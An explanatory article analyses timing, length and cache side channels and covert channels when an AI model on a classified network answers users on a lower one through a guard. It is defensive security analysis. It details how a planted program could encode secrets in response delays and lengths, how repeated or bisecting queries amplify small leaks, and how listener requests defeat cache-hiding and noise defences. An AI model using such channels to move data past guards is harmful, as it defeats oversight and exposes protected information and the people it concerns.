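# Timing, length and metadata leaks when an AI model's answers cross between security domains

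## A model that reads secrets and answers across a boundary

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Governments now run such models on classified networks, where they can read secret reports and answer questions about them. People on less restricted networks may also want those answers, which then have to cross from one network to another. A checking system can inspect every word of an answer as it leaves, but the secrets that the model read can also affect when the answer arrives, how long it is, whether it arrives at all, how long the computers were busy producing it, and what records they kept. Computer scientists have studied leaks of this kind since the early 1970s.

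### Security domains and the guard between them

A security domain is a set of systems and people under one security policy. The US military's SIPRNet, which carries information up to Secret, is one security domain, and its unclassified NIPRNet is another. When two domains connect, the more restricted one is called High and the less restricted one Low. The labels are relative, so a Secret network is High when connected to an unclassified one and Low when connected to a Top Secret one. If both domains have the same classification, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) says that the owner of the connection takes responsibility for the High side and treats every other domain as Low.

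Information may move up from Low to High, but to keep secrets out of Low, an item may move down only after someone with the authority to decide has judged it fit for Low. *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), from New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, also forbids gateways from carrying data directly from a Secret network to an unclassified one, or from a Top Secret network to anything below Secret.

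A cross-domain solution is an approved system that controls transfer or access between security domains. It blocks everything except what fits a policy its owners set in advance. A component called the guard inspects each message and releases or blocks it.

Some cross-domain solutions transfer messages and files. Others only let a user view and control the desktop of a machine in another domain, sending keystrokes one way and a picture of the screen back. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts this when a High user views a Low desktop. It warns against ever accessing classified information from an untrusted Low device, because the device could capture whatever the screen shows. A Low office therefore cannot use a High model through a remote screen, so its questions and the model's answers have to travel as messages through a transfer solution with a guard.

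The guard bases its decision on the message it receives. It checks that the message has a permitted format, reads its classification label, searches it for forbidden terms, may send it to a human reviewer, and then releases or blocks it. Suppose the model produces the same sentence twice, once after two seconds and once after thirty. The guard makes the same decision both times because the text is identical, but Low receives the sentence after a different wait. This happens even when the guard works correctly, because the wait isn't part of the message and rules about message contents can't catch it.

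Cross-domain solutions do some monitoring of traffic patterns as well as content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists a function called flow control, which monitors the size, volume and quantity of traffic and acts when they pass a threshold or when something arrives at an unusual time. Flow control would catch a flood of messages at three in the morning, but not the difference between a two-second and a thirty-second response, since both delays are ordinary. Writing about data hidden in complex files, the same agency says that a cross-domain solution can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels.

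Sending questions and answers over separate paths doesn't help much either, because the lower network can still record when it sent each question and when the answer arrived. The GCSB requires physically separate upward and downward paths between highly classified networks and lower ones, each with a diode, a device that lets data pass only one way.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the prompt, which is the question together with any instructions and documents that the surrounding software has added. The model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so this stage is quick relative to the prompt's length, though a longer prompt still takes longer. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and it runs once for each token. In each run, it computes a probability for every token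 that might come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit.

The wait for a complete answer is therefore roughly

T = W + P + n × g

where W is the time the request spends in a queue, P the time to process the prompt, n the number of tokens the model writes, and g the inter-token gap, the time between two successive tokens. The time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, is mostly W and P.

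Secret information can affect every term. If the High files hold forty pages on a question's subject and the software fetches them, P grows. If the model writes a longer answer, or long hidden reasoning before it answers, n grows. W and g both rise when other High users are keeping the machines busy, and the fact that the High network is busy may itself be useful to an observer.

Commercial chat services usually stream tokens roughly as the model produces them, so the user can observe their timing. A guard that has to read a whole answer before ruling on it cannot allow streaming. Low then gets only one arrival time and one size per answer, which is much less information. This alone means that measurements from commercial services do not apply unchanged to a guarded boundary.

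### Side channels and covert channels

An observable is anything Low can see apart from the words of an answer, such as its arrival time, its size, an error, a count or a log entry. A side channel is an observable that reveals a secret although nobody on the High side intends it. For example, a Low shipping office asks every morning whether the published notice for a certain harbour still stands, and the cleared answer is always yes. The answer usually takes two seconds. One morning it takes thirty, because new High reports mention the harbour and the model read them all before giving its usual reply. The sentence the guard passed is true and harmless, but the delay gives Low good reason to suspect that High is interested in the harbour.

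A covert channel is an observable that a sender on the High side varies on purpose to signal to Low. For example, software planted on the High system could delay answers, with a long wait for yes and a short one for no. Low would see much the same thing as on the harbour morning. But a side channel reveals only what the computation happened to touch, mixed with the effects of whatever else slowed the machine, while a covert sender chooses the secret and can repeat it until it gets through.

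According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the basic threats to a connection is that someone on Low passes malicious software up to High, and the software leaks data down the return path. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, an older paper on multilevel systems, describes the same danger as a Trojan horse, a program planted by a malicious user that can usually run at higher levels than the one where it entered the system. The channel it exploits is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. According to the same paper, a malicious user who already holds a high clearance does not need a covert channel to compromise High data, so the concern is planted programs more than treacherous people.

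The distinction goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The confinement problem is how to run that program so that it cannot pass the customer's data to its owner. Blocking the program's access to other people's files is not enough, because it could lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program notices. It could also encode data in the bill, which the owner has to see, though a suitably restricted bill format would limit this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Or it could vary how heavily it used the disk and memory, so that a program running at the same time would find the machine slower or faster. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code would still get a message through as long as the effect was not zero.

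Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. His list still mostly applies if High is the customer, the model is the service and Low is the service's owner. The bill becomes a count of tokens, and the load on the disk becomes the load on a graphics processor. Lampson also required that a confined program remember nothing from one call to the next. A model server with a prefix cache breaks that rule because it stores the results of processing earlier prompts so that later requests with the same opening run faster.

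The old problem differs from the new one in that Lampson's service leaks on purpose. When an honest program's running time reveals a secret, people now call the leak a side channel, but Lampson's note has no separate name for it. Both kinds of leak can use the same mechanism, so they are easy to confuse. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, define a timing channel as one that carries information by "when something happens (rather than what)", which covers both.

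Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance everything the program puts into such channels, and that the operating system enforce the choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Applied to everything Low can see, this would amount to noninterference, meaning that Low observes the same thing whatever the High secrets are. Lampson expected enforcement to be inefficient. As a less demanding alternative, he suggested tolerating some leakage and bounding the channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry per answer or per second.

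In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner thought that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to bring an "unreasonable performance penalty", as lecture slides from Purdue University quote him. One idea was to show each program only a virtual clock that moved with the program's own activity. Lipner was unsure that this could work, because users can also tell time outside the system, for example from a clock on the shipping office wall.

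### Three arrangements

Who can observe what depends on how the model connects to the outside.

In the query arrangement, Low users send questions up and the High model's answers come down through the guard. The observers are the users themselves, the administrators of the Low network, and anyone who has broken into it. They can see when each question left, when its answer arrived, how long the answer is, and whether they got a refusal, an error or nothing. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the message can usually still see its size and timing. Low users also choose the questions, so they can ask the same one on Monday and Thursday and compare the waits. This control makes the query arrangement the most exposed to timing leaks.

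In the summary feed, a High model sends summaries down to Low without being asked, such as a daily digest for an allied force. The recipients cannot time the model's work because they do not know when it began, but they can see when each summary arrives, how long it is and how many come in a day. If they normally receive two summaries a night and one night receive nine, they can tell that something has happened before reading any of them, and a night with none may reveal just as much.

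In the shared-hardware arrangement, information can leak without any answer crossing a boundary. The High model runs on leased or shared equipment that outsiders observe. Another customer's program on the same processors may detect when they slow down. The data centre operator sees power draw and traffic volumes, the supplier counts tokens for the invoice, and support staff read logs. All of these observers count as Low. The guard does not help because it sits on the message path, and these leaks do not pass through it.

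This last arrangement is plausible. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only classified deployment that runs OpenAI's own safety software and keeps cleared OpenAI staff in the loop. Cleared staff are a much smaller worry than strangers on the same server, but they are outside the department and could learn something about how the system runs.

### What is publicly known about models on classified networks

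Most public information comes from the United States, and most of it concerns contracts. *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews, says that in February 2026 only Anthropic's models were available in classified settings, through third parties, and that officials wanted frontier models at every classification level. In May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that would deploy their systems on the department's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that level 6 holds information up to Secret and level 7 holds highly restricted data, and that it was unclear when the models would arrive or what the department would use them for.

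In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the move from Anthropic to other suppliers was about 90% complete. Michael also said that military users of Maven, a Palantir system, had found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either ChatGPT or Anthropic's model. His remark suggests that differences in speed between models can be large enough for users to notice without instruments, in which case an observer might be able to tell from the wait which model had answered.

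As of March 2026, these models read classified data but had not been trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes plans for such training in accredited data centres. This would widen the problem because the model itself would then contain secrets, which could affect any answer, even when the software had fetched no classified file.

None of these accounts describes a model on one network answering users on a lower one. The closest is a proposal in *Bridging the gap*, an October 2025 Nextgov commentary that recommends cross-domain solutions for connecting users to AI tools across classification levels. Its two authors work for Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Their one worked example covers the easy direction, in which public images and posts travel up to a classified model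 and the analyst who reads the results is already on the High side. They do not discuss what the timing or length of an answer might reveal when it is sent down to a lower network.

It is not publicly known whether anyone runs the query arrangement today, and no measurements of these leaks at a real classified boundary appear to be public. The evidence comes from commercial AI services, shared servers, and older research on multilevel systems, which are single machines that hold data at several classifications. Some of it applies to classified boundaries better than the rest. Generating tokens takes time on any network, but a classified boundary has features that a chat service lacks. The GCSB notes that gateways out of highly classified networks generally carry only highly structured formal messages, which free-form prose is not, and it requires a designated person to authorise everything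 that leaves. If someone reads each answer before release, the minutes this takes may hide differences of seconds in the model's response time. But an answer that makes the reader hesitate will also arrive late, and Low can see that delay too.

### An office with 200 questions a day

Suppose an office on a Secret network (Low) sends 200 questions a day to a model on a Top Secret network (High). The answers run from 20 to 800 tokens and take 2 to 60 seconds to produce. Each answer reaches the guard whole, and Low sees when it arrives and how large it is.

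If length alone explained the difference in waiting time, the extra 780 tokens would account for the extra 58 seconds, or about 0.074 seconds per token, leaving roughly half a second for the queue and the prompt. Low could then learn almost nothing from the arrival time that it had not already learned from the size. But on a day like the harbour morning, an answer of 20 tokens takes 30 seconds, and writing it accounts for only about a second and a half. Something else on the High side took up nearly all the rest, and a curious person in the Low office would want to know what it was.

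One unusual delay proves little, since a busy machine can also cause it. But at 200 questions a day over 250 working days, the office receives 50,000 answers a year, and it can ask about the same harbour as often as it likes.

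## Measuring what an observable gives away

How much Low learns from fifty thousand answers a year depends on how much each one reveals. Computer scientists measure this in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities an observer can tell apart. There are several ways to count bits, and a delay can leak half a bit by one measure and nothing by another because the two quantify different things.

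### Noninterference

The strictest standard is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines formally. A machine is noninterfering if, for any sequence of commands from High and Low users, removing all the High commands doesn't change what a Low user sees at the end. In one of the paper's examples, High can create, change and delete a file. If those commands don't interfere with a Low user, and the file did not exist at the start, the machine will report to that user that there is no such file, whatever High has done with it.

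The harbour morning fails this test only if the wait counts as something Low sees. The answer takes 30 seconds with the new High reports in place, and two seconds when the commands that filed them are removed. Goguen and Meseguer's machine moves from one state to the next, and its outputs are things like screen displays and printed listings. They left aside whatever users might learn outside the system. An engineer could therefore prove a system noninterfering in a model without a clock, and the real system could still leak through its timing. When an AI model answers across a boundary, the proof has to treat the answer's arrival time and size as outputs.

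A second difficulty is that many systems have to reveal something that depends on their secrets, as Smith points out in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). An election system must announce the tally, and a password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password. A High model must also reveal something, because its cleared answers are meant to draw on High files. A designer can still require the wait to be the same for all secrets that would lead to the same cleared words. A Low user who can read the answer learns nothing more from its length, because the words already determine it, but an eavesdropper who can't read the answer can still learn something from it.

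### Average leakage and capacity

If some leakage is unavoidable, the next thing to know is how much. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the observer's uncertainty about the secret beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

Here S is the secret, O is the observable, and H is Shannon entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible values, where p is the probability of each. In one of Smith's examples, a program takes a random 32-bit number and copies its last five bits to Low. The observer's uncertainty falls from 32 bits to 27, so the program leaks five bits.

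A delay is a noisy signal. Suppose High has new reports about the harbour on 10% of days. On those days, 90% of answers take more than ten seconds, compared with 10% on other days, when the machine is sometimes busy. Before asking, the Low office has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether there are new reports, since "no new reports" is already a good guess. After a long wait the chance of new reports is 50%, and after a short wait it is about 1%. Averaged over both outcomes, 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain, so the wait leaks about 0.21 bits.

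That figure is the average amount the system gives away when nobody is deliberately signalling to the observer, so it depends on how often High actually has new reports.

A deliberate sender can choose how often to send each signal, and capacity is the highest mutual information that any such choice can achieve. If a planted program asks for the slow answer half the time instead of one time in ten, the same noisy delay carries 0.53 bits per answer, which is the most that any code could get through in the long run with this delay. The program could also change the delay itself, for example by making slow answers take a full minute so that they couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a busy machine. This would make the channel less noisy and increase its capacity.

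### The chance of a correct guess

Smith objected that mutual information can understate a dangerous leak. He compared two programs that handle a random secret number, say 64 bits long. The first reveals the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the second looks slightly worse, leaking 9 bits to the first's 8.2 or so. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves an observer 55 bits to guess, with about one chance in 36 million billion of getting them right in a single guess.

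He proposed a measure that starts from the guess. Call the probability that an observer's best single guess is right the vulnerability, V. Min-entropy leakage is then

log₂ (V after observing / V before observing)

where the first V is an average over everything the observer might see. By this measure Smith's first program leaks about 61 bits and his second leaks 9, which fits the danger much better.

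Min-entropy leakage can also miss useful information, as in the harbour example. Before asking, the office's best guess is "no new reports", which is right 90% of the time. That is still the best guess after a short wait, and after a long one "new reports" is equally likely. Averaged over short and long waits, the best guess is still right 90% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. Yet a long wait raises the chance of new reports from 10% to 50%, which anyone with an interest in the harbour would want to know. A score of zero here therefore does not mean noninterference. Smith himself doubted that a single number could describe many different threats precisely.

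### How much the example office could leak

For the Low office with 200 questions a day, the simplest calculation is to count the outputs Low can tell apart. Smith proved that if the secret fully determines the output and all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage and capacity both equal the base-two logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

If Low reads arrival times to the nearest second, waits of 2 to 60 seconds give 59 possible values, or 5.9 bits. Lengths of 20 to 800 tokens give 781 values, or 9.6 bits. Together they give 59 × 781 = 46,079 combinations, so one answer can carry at most about 15.5 bits. At 200 answers a day, that is up to about 3,100 bits, or 387 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

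Only a deliberate sender could come near this figure. A planted program would need complete control of both the wait and the length, a code agreed with someone on Low, and no interference from other traffic. Even then, some combinations of wait and length are impossible, because a program can delay an answer but can't produce 800 tokens in two seconds. At the 0.074 seconds per token worked out earlier, this rules out roughly half the combinations, which removes only one bit and leaves about 14.5 bits per answer.

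The ceiling also depends on how precisely Low can measure arrival times. If Low could read them to a tenth of a second, there would be 581 possible waits, and the ceiling for timing alone would be 9.2 bits. Whether Low could use the extra bits depends on how much the network and the guard blur the arrival times. This count leaves out refusals and missing answers, which would add more possibilities.

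Accidental leakage is normally far lower. The length of an honest answer depends mostly on the question, which Low wrote, and the wait depends mostly on that length and on who else is using the machine. Most of the variation that Low observes is therefore unrelated to any secret. Mutual information also cannot exceed the observer's uncertainty about the secret, so if the only secret that affects the wait is a yes or a no, Low can learn at most one bit, however accurate its clock. In the harbour example, the wait could carry up to 5.9 bits but leaked only 0.21, and most of the office's questions would involve nothing as sensitive.

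### The thresholds of 1985

Once a leak's rate has been measured, somebody has to decide whether it is too high. The US Defense Department did so in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which it adopted in December 1985 as a standard for rating secure computers. The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats anything over 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal normally produced output.

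The guideline treats covert channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because every multilevel system has slow covert channels deep in its design, and closing them tends to slow the machine for legitimate users. For channels faster than one bit in ten seconds, it recommends that administrators be able to audit their use wherever possible, so that they can catch a serious leak and deal with it.

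Over an eight-hour working day, the office's arrival times could carry at most 0.04 bits per second and its lengths 0.07. Each rate is below the auditing threshold of 0.1, but their sum, 0.11, is slightly above it. Under the criteria, developers assess the maximum rate of each channel separately. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) advised evaluators to consider channels in combination as well, although the criteria did not require it. Averaged over 24 hours instead of eight, the combined rate falls to 0.036, which is below the threshold.

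These thresholds were meant for planted programs on multilevel systems, so they offer little guidance on accidental leaks or on a guarded link between two networks. Gligor wrote that even for those systems, the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". He wanted each site to set its own limits after studying what an attacker there would want.

### The argument that a slow channel is harmless

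A limit on speed protects secrets only if something like the following argument holds.

1. Secrets worth stealing are long, so a slow channel carries off only a trivial part of them.
2. The sender therefore needs a lot of time, during which auditors may notice the leak or the secret may go stale.
3. The channel's rate stays constant, so its long-run capacity also limits what it can carry in a short time.

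If all three are true, a slow enough channel does no harm.

For some secrets, even a fast covert channel can be tolerable. Gligor describes a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. After an hour, it would have leaked less than 0.2% of a full collection, and auditors would have had a good chance to notice. Gligor was willing to tolerate that channel, although it is a hundred times faster than the rate classified as high in the Orange Book.

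Gligor's other example is a 64-bit encryption key used for an eight-hour login session. At 0.1 bits per second, the rate below which the Orange Book doesn't call for auditing, the whole key leaks in under 11 minutes and is exposed for the rest of the session. To make the leak take as long as the session, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate he accepted for the satellite images.

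The office's channel is much faster than 0.002. At 15.5 bits per answer, a planted program could send a 64-bit key in five answers, or about 12 minutes of an ordinary working day. A 256-bit key, a common size today, would take 17 answers, or about 40 minutes. So the first premise fails for keys, and so does the second, because a short secret takes little time to send.

If the secret is whether a certain person is an informant, it is one bit long, and a sender could pass it in just over eight minutes even at 0.002 bits per second. Any limit low enough to protect it for a year would leave almost nothing that Low could observe. A limit on the leak rate suits only systems that stay secure unless information keeps leaking at a high enough rate. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes these from systems that are compromised as soon as a small,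 fixed amount of information gets out.

The informant case also shows that average leakage can badly understate the harm. Suppose Low thinks there is one chance in 100 that the person is an informant, and the wait is as noisy as in the harbour example. A long wait raises the chance to about one in 12, which could be enough for a hostile security service to start following the person. The average leakage is still only 0.025 bits per answer, because long waits are uncommon and mostly false alarms.

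The third premise is the least obvious, and Moskowitz and Kang (1994) showed in *Covert Channels* that it can fail completely. They imagined a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one clock tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. It delivers four bits in the first 15 ticks, yet its capacity is zero because capacity is a long-run average and the channel keeps getting slower. Another of their examples carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero. Something similar can happen with a prefix cache. The first request with a given opening may reveal whether anyone has recently used that opening, but it also fills the cache, so an immediate repeat reveals nothing new.

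Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies what length of message may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy, before the leak becomes unacceptable. The owner of an encryption key might worry about a leak of 64 correct bits within eight hours. For the informant, the limit would have to cover a single bit leaked at any time, even with accuracy well short of certainty.

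### The same question for months

The second premise, that time works against the sender, doesn't hold for accidental leakage, where there is no sender to catch and the observer may have as long as they like. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence against timing leaks from the caches of language model servers, bounds the total leakage over many queries by adding up the capacity of each one. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses the same reasoning to bound the number of queries: if each reply leaks ℓ bits on average, an attacker needs at least H/ℓ queries to learn a secret of H bits. In *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), the minimum number of queries is also inversely proportional to the information in each reply. None of these bounds makes a small leak safe, because they only show how many queries are too few to learn the secret.

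Suppose the wait before a yes-or-no answer points to the right answer only 55% of the time. Its capacity is about 0.007 bits per answer, or 0.00005 bits per second at 200 questions per working day, which is far below every limit mentioned so far. But if the Low office asks the same question once every working morning for a year and goes with the answer the waits point to most often, it will be right about 94% of the time. If it asks four times a day, that rises to about 99.9%.

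Repeating a query to average out the noise only works if the secret stays the same and the noise is fresh each time. If a High analyst resolves the matter in March, the secret changes, and combining later answers with earlier ones makes the estimate worse. If the server stores its first answer and repeats it, asking again adds nothing. Someone might also notice the repeated queries. A limit in bits per second doesn't account for these details of a particular system. A leakage budget at least limits the right quantity, which is the total leaked over a stated period.

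Low can also learn faster by changing the question. Smith compares guessing a password with searching for a number by asking each time whether it is above or below some value. Either kind of question leaks one bit by his measure, but repeated comparisons can find the secret in far fewer questions than repeated guesses. Suppose the Low office has a list of 1,000 people, one of whom is an informant, and the wait reliably reveals whether a question concerns that person. Asking about one name at a time could take 999 questions, while asking about half the remaining names each time takes at most ten.

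## Delay before the answer

Even if a guard holds each answer until it is complete, the time to first token still adds to Low's wait. When the cleared answer is a bare yes, as with the harbour question, the model writes only a token or two, so nearly all of the wait comes before it starts writing.

### Waiting in the queue

An engine, the program that runs a model, processes a batch of tokens from several requests in each step, up to a fixed budget, and leaves the rest for a later step. *Fairway* (Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues, 2026) replayed a one-minute spike of requests that pushed an engine to 114% of its capacity. When the engine took requests in order of arrival, the median time to first token rose to 5.9 seconds. If High analysts all started asking about the same incident, they would cause a similar spike on a shared engine, and Low users would notice the delay even if their own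 questions were unrelated.

A single High user can delay other sessions by sending a long prompt. In an experiment in *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026), four sessions were generating answers when another request arrived with a prompt of 500, 2,000 or 6,000 tokens. Longer prompts delayed the four sessions more.

### Finding and reading documents

The software around a model often searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the search typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds. Processing the passages can take much longer. *CacheClip* (2025) puts typical prompts of this kind at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, most of them retrieved text. In the system that Alikhani and colleagues tested, a prompt of 1,000 tokens took about 0.14 seconds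 to process and one of 10,000 tokens took 1.4 seconds. At that rate, forty pages of High reports, at roughly 500 tokens a page, would add 2.8 seconds. A larger model that ran ten times slower would need 28 seconds, about the extra delay on the harbour morning.

Other measurements show that retrieved text slows a model down. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the first token took about nine seconds with full documents in the prompt and roughly half that with summaries. *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026) reports that one model took 0.31 seconds to answer without retrieved text and 1.83 seconds with it. A slower model went from 26 seconds to 29, a difference that would be harder to spot in a single answer.

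Other causes of delay can hide the effect of prompt length. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared long prompts with shorter ones built from retrieved passages and found no significant difference in total waiting time over 324 paired observations. It lists network delays, caching, the search for passages and the length of the answers among the likely reasons.

The software determines whether the prompt grows when High has more documents. In one of Alikhani and colleagues' tests, on financial filings, every prompt contained five passages, totalling about 1,500 tokens. With that design, fifty new High reports about the harbour might change which five passages the model reads, but would hardly change how many tokens it processes. Software that adds every passage above some relevance score, or reads whole reports, would leak much more.

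### Text the engine has already processed

A prefix cache brings the variation back. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, stores its results in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it in the prompt also matches. In the test on financial filings, all five passages were already in the cache for about half the requests, so the engine had to process only the question, a few tens of tokens. As *Crossflow* (2026) points out, a long prompt that is mostly cached can take less work to process than a short new one.

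A secret can shorten the wait for an answer as well as lengthen it. A surprisingly quick answer about the harbour may mean that someone on High has just retrieved the same documents. *CacheSmith* (2026) notes that retrieval tends to favour a small set of popular passages, so such overlaps are likely.

Some engines increase the difference by serving the requests with the most reusable text first. During Alikhani and colleagues' one-minute spike, this kept the median time to first token at 0.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 15 seconds under one ranking rule and 42 seconds under another.

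### Hidden reasoning and review

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the software can remove it before the user sees anything, but the time it took remains visible. At the example office's rate of 0.074 seconds per token, 400 hidden tokens take about 30 seconds, so a few extra paragraphs of reasoning could also explain the whole delay on the harbour morning. At the speeds Alikhani and colleagues measured, 400 extra tokens in the prompt would add about 0.06 seconds.

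Reasoning can also contain secrets that the answer leaves out. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would disclose protected records. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. These results show what the reasoning contains, not how long it takes. But a model that considers whether to withhold a secret has to write tokens to do so, which takes time, and a guard that reads only the answer will find nothing wrong.

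The guard's review comes last. Automatic checks are usually quick, but if one flags a word, the answer may go to a human reviewer. If the model used that word only because it had read a High report, the extra wait reveals something about High even when the reviewer changes nothing. The wait also depends on the reviewer's backlog, which grows when High has a lot to release.

### Where the time saved by a cache goes

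Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, studied the prefix cache by comparing two worlds. In the hit world, one customer of a shared engine, the victim, has recently sent a certain text. In the miss world, the victim has instead sent a different text of the same length that nobody else uses. An attacker with a few ordinary accounts then sends a request containing the first text, called the probe, and tries to work out which world it is in. Under noninterference, the cache is safe only if everything the attacker can observe from then on, including the timing of its later requests, its bills and any refusals, is equally likely in both worlds.

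Sun and Xiao timed the requests queued behind the probe, whereas most earlier attacks timed the probe itself. The engines they studied never idle while work is waiting, so when a hit lets the engine skip part of the probe, each request behind it starts and finishes earlier by the full time saved. On an otherwise idle engine running a model with 8 billion parameters, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind the probe finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. A hit of 16 tokens saves only about a millisecond of computing, but because the engine works in whole steps, Sun and Xiao could arrange for even this to move seven of the eight requests behind the probe forward by a full step, about 160 milliseconds.

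The attacker can therefore ignore the response to the probe and watch short requests of its own, which Sun and Xiao call listeners. They score the attack by its advantage, the chance that the attacker says "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance that it says so when the text isn't. Guessing scores 0 and always being right scores 1. With real customer traffic replayed at up to half the engine's capacity, listeners gave an advantage of at least 0.98 from a single probe for texts of 256 tokens or more. Under the same loads, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens.

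A positive result is more likely to be wrong when few of the texts tested are in the cache. If one in 100 is cached, Sun and Xiao's bounds guarantee only that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time. If one in 1,000 is cached, the guaranteed minimum drops to 14%.

The attack also generally requires that no other request enter the engine or move ahead in the queue during the reading. The engine must have spare memory, and the victim's text must still be in the cache. On a loaded engine, the attacker must fit dozens of requests into about a tenth of a second. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mostly because the engine had already discarded the victim's text to make room. At nine-tenths, the attacker's requests and the ordinary traffic together overloaded the engine.

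Spreading requests over four engines without regard to their caches cut a single probe's advantage to 0.11 or less for a 1,024-token text, but honest users lose the cache's benefit in the same proportion. Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service, and their attack only tests for a text the attacker already has.

Low can't test whether someone on High has recently given the model a classified report, because Low doesn't have the report's text. It does have the published harbour notice, and could test for that. In a similar experiment, Sun and Xiao's victim put questions to a retrieval system holding 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim was asking tried to pick which of four passages the system had fetched first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle engine and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for guessing.

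*Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) found that ordinary prefix attacks don't work against retrieval systems, because the engine can't reuse a cached passage if anything before it differs. The first passage is presumably an exception, because only a fixed template comes before it.

The attack would be hard to carry out through a guard. An office that sends 200 questions a day can't send dozens in a tenth of a second, and Sun and Xiao guarantee the reading only if arrival times are accurate to within about 38 milliseconds. An outsider who shares the engine and can send it requests directly faces neither obstacle.

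### Hiding the hit, or burying it in noise

Some proposed defences delay a cache hit until it looks like a miss. Sun and Xiao evaluated a perfect version, in which the probe's response was identical in the two worlds, and the listeners still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only text that a detector classifies as harmless, but an attacker can still test for whatever the engine does share. Another defence flags stored text once a second customer has used it. Sun and Xiao could read those flags with an advantage of at least 0.97.

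Random delay helps only if there is a lot of it. One proposal adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which left the advantage above 0.98 under load. The attacker can average the noise away, since every listener behind the probe carries the same shift. Suppose it compares k listeners ahead of the probe with k behind it, the shift is s and the noise has standard deviation σ. If the engine's own timing hardly varies, the advantage is at least

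2Φ(s√k / (2√2 × σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight listeners on each side, reducing this to 0.1 takes noise of about eight times the shift, or 0.55 seconds for a shift of 69 milliseconds. Sun and Xiao also tried exponentially distributed delays, in which most are short and a few are long. An advantage of 0.1 then required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the version of the attack.

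Delays of several seconds would ruin a chat service, but the Low office already waits up to a minute and might hardly notice them. An advantage of 0.1 still isn't safe. If hit and miss are equally likely, an observer with that advantage guesses right 55% of the time. Enough repetition can turn those guesses into a fairly reliable answer, for example if High analysts consult the same notice every day.

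### Any benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao trace these failures to a single cause, which is that a customer can observe everything it gets from the service: its answers, their timing and its bill. If a shared cache speeds up its answers, the customer can notice this and infer that somebody else has sent the same text.

Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that no attacker within the service's rate limits can detect any one text in another account's requests with an advantage above ε. Suppose also that k other accounts have sent a text, and that R is the gap between the best and worst outcomes for the customer, such as the longest wait it could face. Then those accounts' use of the text can improve the customer's average outcome by at most

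R × k × ε

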